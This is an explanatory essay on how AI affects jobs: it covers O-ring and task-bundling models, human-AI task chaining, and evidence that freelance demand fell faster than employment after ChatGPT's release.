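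The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies the qualities of a job's tasks. If a job has five equally long tasks, and an AI does four perfectly and the fifth at a quality of 0.2, its average quality is 0.84 but the value of the result is 0.2. The representative's records and letters could be flawless and still be worth little to the hotel chain if nobody escalates its complaint.

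So the average can be far too high for an AI working alone. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that the model has a different implication when a person does the remaining tasks. In their version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

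For example, suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the job's output is the product of the four qualities. Spending two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does one task at the same quality, the worker has about 2.67 hours for each of the other three, and the value rises to about 38. Even if the machine does the task only half as well, the value is about 19. So a firm may want to use an AI that does worse than a professional on a benchmark, because the professional's time adds more value on other tasks.

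Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up the automation risk of each task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this. The worker's pay can even rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks limit the value of everything else. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two occupations with the same average exposure can have different prospects if exposure is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across the whole job in the other.

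### How strong are the weak links?

Multiplying qualities is an extreme assumption. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution, written σ, for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ is below 1, so every task is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. With a fixed list of tasks, output is

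*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*. When σ is 0.5, this becomes 1 divided by the sum of the 1/*Y*ᵢ. Ten tasks with an output of 10 each then give a total of 1. If AI multiplies the output of nine of them by ten, the average task produces 9.1 times as much, but the total rises only to about 5.3. With unlimited output on those nine tasks, the total would reach 10, the output of the one task that AI did not improve. Firms would want to move people to that task, which would raise the limit.

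Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Epoch AI disputes the assumption about σ, the elasticity of substitution, for remote and in-person work. US GDP fell by about 9% from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020, when roughly a third of workers had switched to working from home and millions of others had stopped working. Epoch AI takes this modest fall as evidence that remote work replaces in-person work fairly easily, with σ well above 1. It estimates that automating all remote work could double GDP even if σ were 0.5.

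However, as Epoch AI acknowledges, much of the work may have been possible from home all along. People who moved home also kept doing their whole jobs, including using their judgement and working with colleagues, so the pandemic is weak evidence about what happens when a machine takes over some of a person's tasks and leaves the rest.

A firm can sometimes create a substitute for a task that depends on judgement. The appliance company could send a free replacement part to everyone who complains, and then deciding whose complaint deserves the manager's time would barely matter. How far σ falls below 1 in a particular job therefore depends partly on what the firm is willing to pay for.

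### When a bundle comes apart

The formula also assumes that the 16 benchmark-like hours can be removed from the job while the other 24 remain. Whether this is possible depends on why the job's tasks are combined in the first place.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tasks. The first needs three units of skill and takes one hour, the second needs one unit and takes two hours, and the third needs two units and takes two hours. The firm pays an hourly wage proportional to the total skill a job requires. The person who finishes the first task needs three hours to hand it over to somebody else, and handing over the second takes half an hour.

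| Who does what | Cost if handing over takes no time | Cost with hand-over time |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One person does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One person does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 30 |

If hand-overs took no time, the firm's cheapest option would be to hire three specialists. Counting hand-over time, it is slightly cheaper to pay one person to do the first two tasks, even though that person is overqualified for the second. If hand-over times halved, three specialists would be cheapest again, at 13.75. An AI that wrote good hand-over notes but did none of a job's tasks could therefore lead a firm to split up the job.

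*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak, so AI does that task and the job shrinks to the other one. The firm then needs fewer people unless lower prices bring in enough new customers. If separating them is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI helps with the task it can do while a person still provides the whole service.

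Luis Garicano's *The task is not the job*, a general-audience essay in Silicon Continent, describes three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks. One is not knowing in advance which task a customer will need, as when a routine call about a bug uncovers a bigger problem with the account. Another is that doing one task helps with the next, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. The third is shared responsibility, since it can be hard to say whose fault a mistake was when an AI drafted the document and a person signed it.

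Garicano cites a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to notice what customers were not saying outright and to prevent conversations that might end up on social media. A senior manager said separating these duties from routine ones would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would cost too much. This is one manager's account of one firm, but the work resembles the representative's job, where nobody knows at the start of a call whether it will end in a form or an escalation.

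According to the same essay, travel agents had a weaker bundle. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remain plan complicated trips, and their average pay rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Benchmark builders separate tasks from jobs before testing AI on them, so a pass rate does not measure how expensive that separation would be in a real firm. If only 8 of the representative's 16 benchmark-like hours can be separated at a reasonable cost, and AI replaces none of the other hours, a pass rate of 0.8 on those 8 hours frees 6.4 hours, or 16% of the week.

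Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), which summarises a talk by Garicano, uses "autonomy threshold" to mean the level of ability at which an AI can work alone. Cruise control is below the threshold for driving and a self-driving car is above it. The threshold is higher in messier jobs, so as benchmark scores rise, AI could make people in those jobs more productive for years before it replaces any of them.

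In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, Serôdio argues that a job's tasks may stay bundled together even if AI is better at every one of them. One reason is that people learn from one part of a job how to do another. Another is that firms employ people because they cannot write contracts for everything, and smarter AI would not solve this, since it would not have access to a worker's private effort and intentions either. This second argument is less persuasive as a reason to prefer a person to an AI, because the firm doesn't have to worry about an AI's effort in the same way. Serôdio also accepts that automation would still happen if AI could do all the tasks more cheaply, because there would then be no need to separate them.

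### Passing work between a person and an AI

Demirer and colleagues show that the order of a job's tasks can matter as much as how many of them AI can do. In their model, a person can ask an AI to do several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last one.

If a job has ten steps that each take a person 5 minutes, it takes 50 minutes without AI. Handing a step to an AI and checking the result takes 1 minute. The AI always succeeds at five of the steps but succeeds only 10% of the time at the other five, so the person is better off doing those. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the person spends 5 minutes supervising the AI and 25 minutes working, for a total of 30. If the easy steps come first, the AI can do all five in one go with 1 minute of supervision, and the total is 26 minutes. A measure of exposure that counts steps would give both versions the same score.

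The advantage of clustering tasks grows with the length of the job. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, with tutoring, where the same tasks are interspersed with the student's questions.

The model also explains why improvements in AI might have little effect for a while and then a large one. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its expected time is the time for one attempt divided by the product of the steps' success rates. For ten steps that each take a minute to supervise, an AI with a 70% success rate per step needs about 14 minutes of supervision if the person checks every step, and 35 if the person checks only the final output. At 95%, checking every step takes about 10.5 minutes and checking only the final output takes less than 2. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a person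 can spot an early error from the final output alone. The second assumption is doubtful for errors like the share price in the wrong unit in the fund report.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on 872 occupations, using records of which O*NET tasks people do with Claude. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, people used AI for fewer tasks where the exposed ones were more scattered through the order of work. On a broad definition of exposure, in occupations that scored 0.1 higher on their index of scatter, which runs up to 1, the share of tasks done with AI was about 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. On a strict definition, the effect was not statistically significant. O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked a GPT model to guess it. They got similar results with ten other prompts, but the evidence is suggestive at best.

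### Saving hours with a low pass rate

So far, *p* has included only work that the AI finishes to an acceptable standard. An AI that fails most of the time can still save a person many hours if its failures are easy to spot and fix.

Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours alone. With AI, the person spends *c* hours writing the brief and checking the output, plus *r* hours fixing the output if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the AI is worth using if that is less than *T*. In these invented cases, *T* is always 10.

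| Case | Pass rate | Brief and check | Putting a failure right | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person starts again after a failure | 16% | 0.5 hours | 10 hours | 8.9 hours | 11% |
| The person repairs the AI's work | 16% | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 3.9 hours | 61% |
| The work is slow to check | 85% | 8 hours | 4 hours | 8.6 hours | 14% |

If a person can repair its work in four hours, the AI with the 16% pass rate saves more than four times as much as the one with the 85% pass rate. A jeweller who gets a decent model of a ring and only has to rebuild the prongs might be in the second row. An accountant who has to trace every figure in a set of accounts might be in the third. The developers in METR's first trial, who were slower with AI, may have been even worse off.

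Demirer and colleagues assume instead that the person tries again until the AI succeeds. If each attempt takes half an hour and succeeds 16% of the time, the expected time is about three hours (0.5 ÷ 0.16). This estimate is too low when failures have a lasting cause. An agent that cannot operate 3D software will probably fail on the tenth attempt for the same reason as on the first.

Checking also has to catch the failures. If the checker misses one failure in ten, an AI that passes 16% of the time leaves a hidden fault in about 8 of every 100 projects, and one that passes 85% of the time leaves a fault in 1 or 2. A low pass rate is therefore a bigger problem for a fund report than for a logo, because the client can see most of what is wrong with a logo.

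Explaining the context adds to *c*. The representative can quickly correct a draft reply to the hotel chain, but typing out the chain's history first could use up the time saved.

### Redrawing the job

All these calculations are for the job as it is today, but firms can change it. If the appliance company reorganised its records so that 24 of the representative's 40 hours resembled benchmark tasks, the first example's figure would rise from 0.44 to 0.56 even if the AI did not improve.

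*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how job boundaries might move. A machine with a standard interface tends to split a job, because anyone can use it and pass on the result. A machine that needs its user's knowledge of the context tends to widen that user's job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital whose AI has begun to read scans. The hospital could create one broad role that combines advising doctors with monitoring the AI, or give each duty to a different specialist. An estimate that assumes the job stays the same would miss either change.

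*AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang, a chain of more than 150 health-check clinics in China, reorganised its radiologists' work. Each clinic used to have about two radiologists. Now an AI reads every scan first and marks suspicious areas, then a radiologist reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement. iKang estimates that this cut reading time by about half. It moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and went from 400 radiologists to 160, while still reading about 8 million images a year.

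By the strict definition of automation, the AI did none of this work, because a person still read every scan, but the number of jobs fell by 60%. Halving the reading time would account for a fall to 200 jobs. The rest may have come from pooling work across branches, since a small branch needs someone on hand even on quiet days, and from bonuses that encouraged the remaining radiologists to read more. The company mostly kept its more experienced people and paid them more.

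Gong and colleagues contrast this with the Mayo Clinic, which increased its radiology staff by 55% over a decade. Radiologists' jobs bundle different tasks in the two places, which may help explain the difference. At iKang, radiologists read images alone at a workstation, and a general physician combined their findings with the patient's other results, so reading images was already separate from the rest of the patient's care. Hospital radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

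People in the same occupation can also do different mixes of tasks. Freund (2025) projects that in highly exposed occupations, such as office and administrative work, people who specialise in processing information will leave and lose pay, while those who are good at coordinating and dealing with customers will stay and earn more. For example, *w* could be 0.8 for a representative who mostly fills in forms and 0.2 for one who mostly calms angry customers.

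## Is outsourced work being replaced faster than work done by employees?

A freelancer who designs logos all day spends almost all their working hours on tasks that a stranger could do from a brief, so their *w*, the share of hours that resembles a benchmark in the formula for a whole job, is close to 1. If AI does better on separable, well-specified work, freelancers should lose work before employees in the same occupations do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers have had four years to test this.

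### What happened on the freelance platforms

The economists Demirci, Hannane and Zhu made one of the first attempts to measure ChatGPT's effect on demand for freelancers, using 1.4 million job posts from a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, posts for work they classed as prone to automation fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, compared with posts for manual-intensive work. This comparison helps separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in demand, most of which should affect both kinds of work.

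Other early studies also found that writers and translators had lost work, but not that freelancers as a whole had. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* found that demand fell for writing and translation, nearly tripled for chatbot and language-processing work, and rose for freelance jobs overall. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, a 2023 study, found that demand fell in the parts of the market closest to what language models do. The number of freelancers looking for that work fell by less, so competition increased. Research by Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, found that competition among freelancers changed while demand held steady.

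Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed freelancers for much longer. They collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022 and whose line of work they could identify. These freelancers had completed 2.26 million contracts since January 2021. Siddiq and Zhang scored each line of work using the 2023 estimates of exposure to language models. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and translation 0.80, the highest on the platform. They then compared how much freelancers' contracts had changed since ChatGPT's release at different levels of exposure.

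Contracts fell by about 7.0% in the most exposed category relative to a category with no exposure. Over the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%. Siddiq and Zhang fitted a straight line between the two extremes, and on that line a freelancer with average exposure lost about 2%.

Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing from the sample. Those who had lost most of their work were presumably the most likely to leave, so the true fall may be larger. Anyone who joined after 2022 is also missing, so work that moved to newcomers counts as lost, which could make the fall look larger than it was.

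Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied what clients look for. They predicted each freelancer's contracts from the person's profile and hourly rate, and measured how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Some of that fall is automatic, because the contributions must add up to a total that was also falling. The rise in price's contribution is harder to explain that way. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and people with strong profiles lost some of their advantage. Clients seem to think that AI has made freelancers more alike, which would happen if many freelancers used it.

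### Small jobs went first

The decline is sharper in platforms' own figures, though these have no comparison group. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, collects many of them. Vollna, a data company, counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 and found fewer posts in 11 of 12 categories. Writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27% and translation by 20%. Translation fell less than the other two even though it is the most exposed category on Siddiq and Zhang's scale, so AI is probably not the only reason for the decline.

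Clients have cut back most on small jobs. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Fiverr, another platform, lost 21.9% of its active buyers in a year, but the number of buyers who completed projects worth $1,000 or more rose by 13%. In the first half of 2026, posts on Upwork for entry-level freelancers fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all posts.

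Small contracts could disappear first even if AI were equally good at large, complicated ones. Coase's explanation of why firms exist suggests a reason. Finding a freelancer, writing the brief and settling the terms may take an hour whether the job costs $50 or $5,000. That hour adds a lot to the cost of a $50 translation, so a client may switch to a somewhat worse translation that arrives in seconds. For a $5,000 project the hour hardly matters, and the client will care more about quality.

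In November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series, which reported that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), from an Indian business news site, gives the figures. AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same line of work and month, but clients offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts, the AI-related ones took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

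Both companies have an interest in the result. Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, and OpenAI presumably wants its products to be seen as creating work as well as removing it. The budget comparison covers only jobs that clients posted, up to April 2026, so it describes the work that AI has brought to the platform but leaves out the jobs that clients no longer post.

New work also attracts new competitors. Huxiu reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. On Freelancer.com, projects involving generative AI drew 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports a more positive result from Upwork's data: freelancers whose jobs were at least a quarter coding earned 11% more for the same jobs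 than when ChatGPT came out.

Upwork presented as a success a freelance marketing specialist with more than 20 years' experience who used AI to cut his time per client from ten hours a week to five. He went from about four clients to eight and charged some new ones 20% more. He still works 40 hours a week, but unless demand grew, other freelancers lost about four clients.

### Firms that stopped paying freelancers

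A drop in contracts doesn't show what clients did instead. Stevens could see more of this because he works at Ramp, a company that manages other firms' spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks how much thousands of American firms paid to freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later. The firms that had relied most on platforms increased their AI spending earlier and by more than the others. Stevens estimates that each dollar these firms cut from platforms was accompanied by 3 cents of extra spending on AI. For firms that had relied on platforms somewhat less, the figure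 was 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

Every firm in the sample had paid a freelance platform in early 2022. Because freelance projects end, some firms would have stopped paying by 2025 even without AI. The heaviest users' platform spending had also been higher in late 2021, so it may have begun to fall before ChatGPT existed. Both would make the estimate of what AI replaced too high. The 3 cents also leave out the time people at the firm now spend writing prompts and checking results.

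The AI companies' share of spending rose by more than five times as much as the platforms' share fell, so firms were clearly buying AI for other reasons too.

### What happened to employees

The best-known evidence on employees is a Stanford study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. According to Stevens's summary of the first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), employment of people at the start of their careers fell sharply in the most AI-exposed occupations relative to older workers, while employment of more experienced people was broadly stable and pay changed little. In the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

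Brynjolfsson and his colleagues explain the difference by age by the kinds of knowledge workers have. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge, the kind in textbooks that language models have read. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which is harder for a model to acquire. If this is right, benchmarks built from outsourceable work do misstate how automatable jobs are, but the reason has little to do with outsourcing, since a written brief mainly tests codified knowledge.

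The evidence elsewhere is weaker. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. One study that Stevens cites found that American industries more exposed to language models gained employment and pay relative to others, particularly for younger and more educated workers.

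Many employees may not have changed how they work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In their national survey, people use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

The figures for freelancers and employees are hard to put side by side, because each study chose its own comparison group.

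| Group | Change | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance posts for automation-prone work, to July 2023 | 21% fewer | Posts for manual-intensive work | Demirci, Hannane and Zhu |
| Upwork freelancers in the most exposed category, to March 2026 | 7.0% fewer contracts | Freelancers in a category with no exposure | Siddiq and Zhang |
| Employees aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | Employment 19% lower | Their peers | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen |
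| Experienced employees in highly exposed jobs, to 2025 | Broadly stable | Their own earlier numbers | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen |

Freelancers have done worse than experienced employees. It is much less clear that they have done worse than young ones.

### Does experience protect people?

Experience seems to help employees more than it helped freelancers. In early platform data, the Oxford Internet Institute found that demand for writing and translation fell most for experienced freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than the rest, and perhaps worse. Siddiq and Zhang also found that strong profiles lost some of their advantage.

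Experienced freelance and staff translators both know the trade, but the staff translator also knows which director hates the word "solutions" and what the company promised its German distributor last year. If experience protects the employee but not the freelancer, the protection may come from knowledge of the organisation, which work benchmarks leave out. This is probably the best labour-market support for the selection argument.

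It has two weaknesses, however. More recently, the number of posts on Upwork fell fastest at entry level, so freelancing may be starting to look more like employment in this respect. Firms also have reasons to keep senior staff other than their knowledge, such as the cost of dismissing them.

### Would freelancers have lost work first anyway?

A client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the next job, and owes no notice or severance. An employer may owe both, and may also have to persuade a manager to give up part of a team. Freelance work could therefore shrink before employees' work does, even if AI were equally good at both.

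Suppose that AI becomes able to do 20% of freelance work and 20% of employees' work on the same day. If freelance contracts last three months, freelance demand falls by 20% within a quarter. If the employer dismisses nobody but doesn't replace the 10% of employees who leave each year, employment is down by only 10% after a year, and a researcher might conclude that freelance work is twice as automatable. After two years, employment is down by 19% and the difference has almost gone.

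On these invented figures, slow adjustment explains a gap in 2023 better than one in 2026. An employer that had not refilled any job since ChatGPT came out would by now have lost about a third of its staff. But the delay starts again each time AI systems improve, and employers have had only months to react to the systems that score highest on the Remote Labor Index.

Employment among 22-to-25-year-olds is a partial check on this. Everyone who was in that age group when ChatGPT came out has since left it, so its size depends heavily on recent hiring and, like freelance demand, can fall quickly without dismissals. Employment in this group has fallen by an amount in the same range as freelance work, which suggests that much of the difference between freelancers and employees as a whole comes from how quickly firms can cut each kind of work. That is evidence against the selection argument, though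 junior employees may also do more of the separable work that resembles freelance projects.

Slow adjustment is also an alternative to Brynjolfsson and his colleagues' explanation. An employer that stops replacing people who leave hires fewer 22-year-olds, whatever those 22-year-olds know. The French figures, which show fewer permanent hires and no fall in headcount, are consistent with slow adjustment. Studying experienced people who change employers could help separate the explanations. If firms are just hiring less, these people should find it as hard to get a new job as graduates do. If tacit knowledge of a trade protects them, they should find it easier. If only knowledge of a particular firm protects them, they should lose that protection when they leave.

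Call centres could provide another test. Outsourced agents follow written rules for an outside client, but they are the supplier's employees and often work under contracts that last for years. If AI replaces separable work first, their jobs should shrink faster than those of in-house agents who handle similar calls. If freelancers lost work mainly because clients could drop them at short notice, the two groups should shrink at about the same rate.

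### Clients who now do it themselves

A lost freelance contract doesn't mean that AI did the job alone. The appliance company may once have paid a freelancer $200 to write product descriptions. Now somebody in marketing drafts them with ChatGPT, corrects the voltage and publishes them. AI is helping an employee do work that the firm used to outsource.

Employees seem to be taking on other people's specialities. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) classified more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the work messages they could link to a particular occupation, 43.5% were about tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives as examples a small-business owner who reviews a contract and a marketer who troubleshoots a website without waiting for a developer. Without AI, either might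 have paid a freelancer, but they might also have asked a colleague or left the job undone.

Some workers who use AI for tasks from other occupations keep doing so. OpenAI's follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), looked at which new tasks people kept doing. It tracked about 6,200 workers, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). Tasks from other occupations that these workers had already tried made up 13.1% of their AI work in April 2026 and 25.9% in July. Workers who had used AI for such a task one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. The share of AI work made up of previously tried tasks was likely to rise to some extent, because the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer.

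*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 573 consultants did data science tasks outside their skills. On three tasks, those given ChatGPT and training in it scored higher than the others but lower than expert data scientists. They were no better than the others at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. A firm that replaces its freelance analyst with employees using ChatGPT gets worse analysis and no new expertise, but that may be good enough for a small question.

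This movement of work makes the gap between freelancers and employees look larger, because freelancers lose contracts while employees gain tasks. The added tasks help keep employees busy, so the firm has less reason to cut staff even if AI is saving them time elsewhere.

However, little of what people ask ChatGPT at work directly replaces a freelancer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced usage data covering 165 kinds of work activity. Using these data, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that help with decisions accounts for 21.6% of American work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. Before ChatGPT, people probably made most of these decisions themselves or asked a colleague, whereas clients on freelance platforms mostly pay for finished work, such as a logo or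 a working website.

Clients are also hiring freelancers to fix or finish AI output. Upwork found that projects of this kind grew by 70% in a year, according to Huxiu. In software and in design, there are now about eight times as many as in 2023. Someone making a children's book might once have paid an illustrator for every picture. Now they might generate the pictures with AI and pay a professional to make the characters look the same on each page and prepare the file for printing. The number of contracts would be unchanged, although the illustrator would have lost most of the work.
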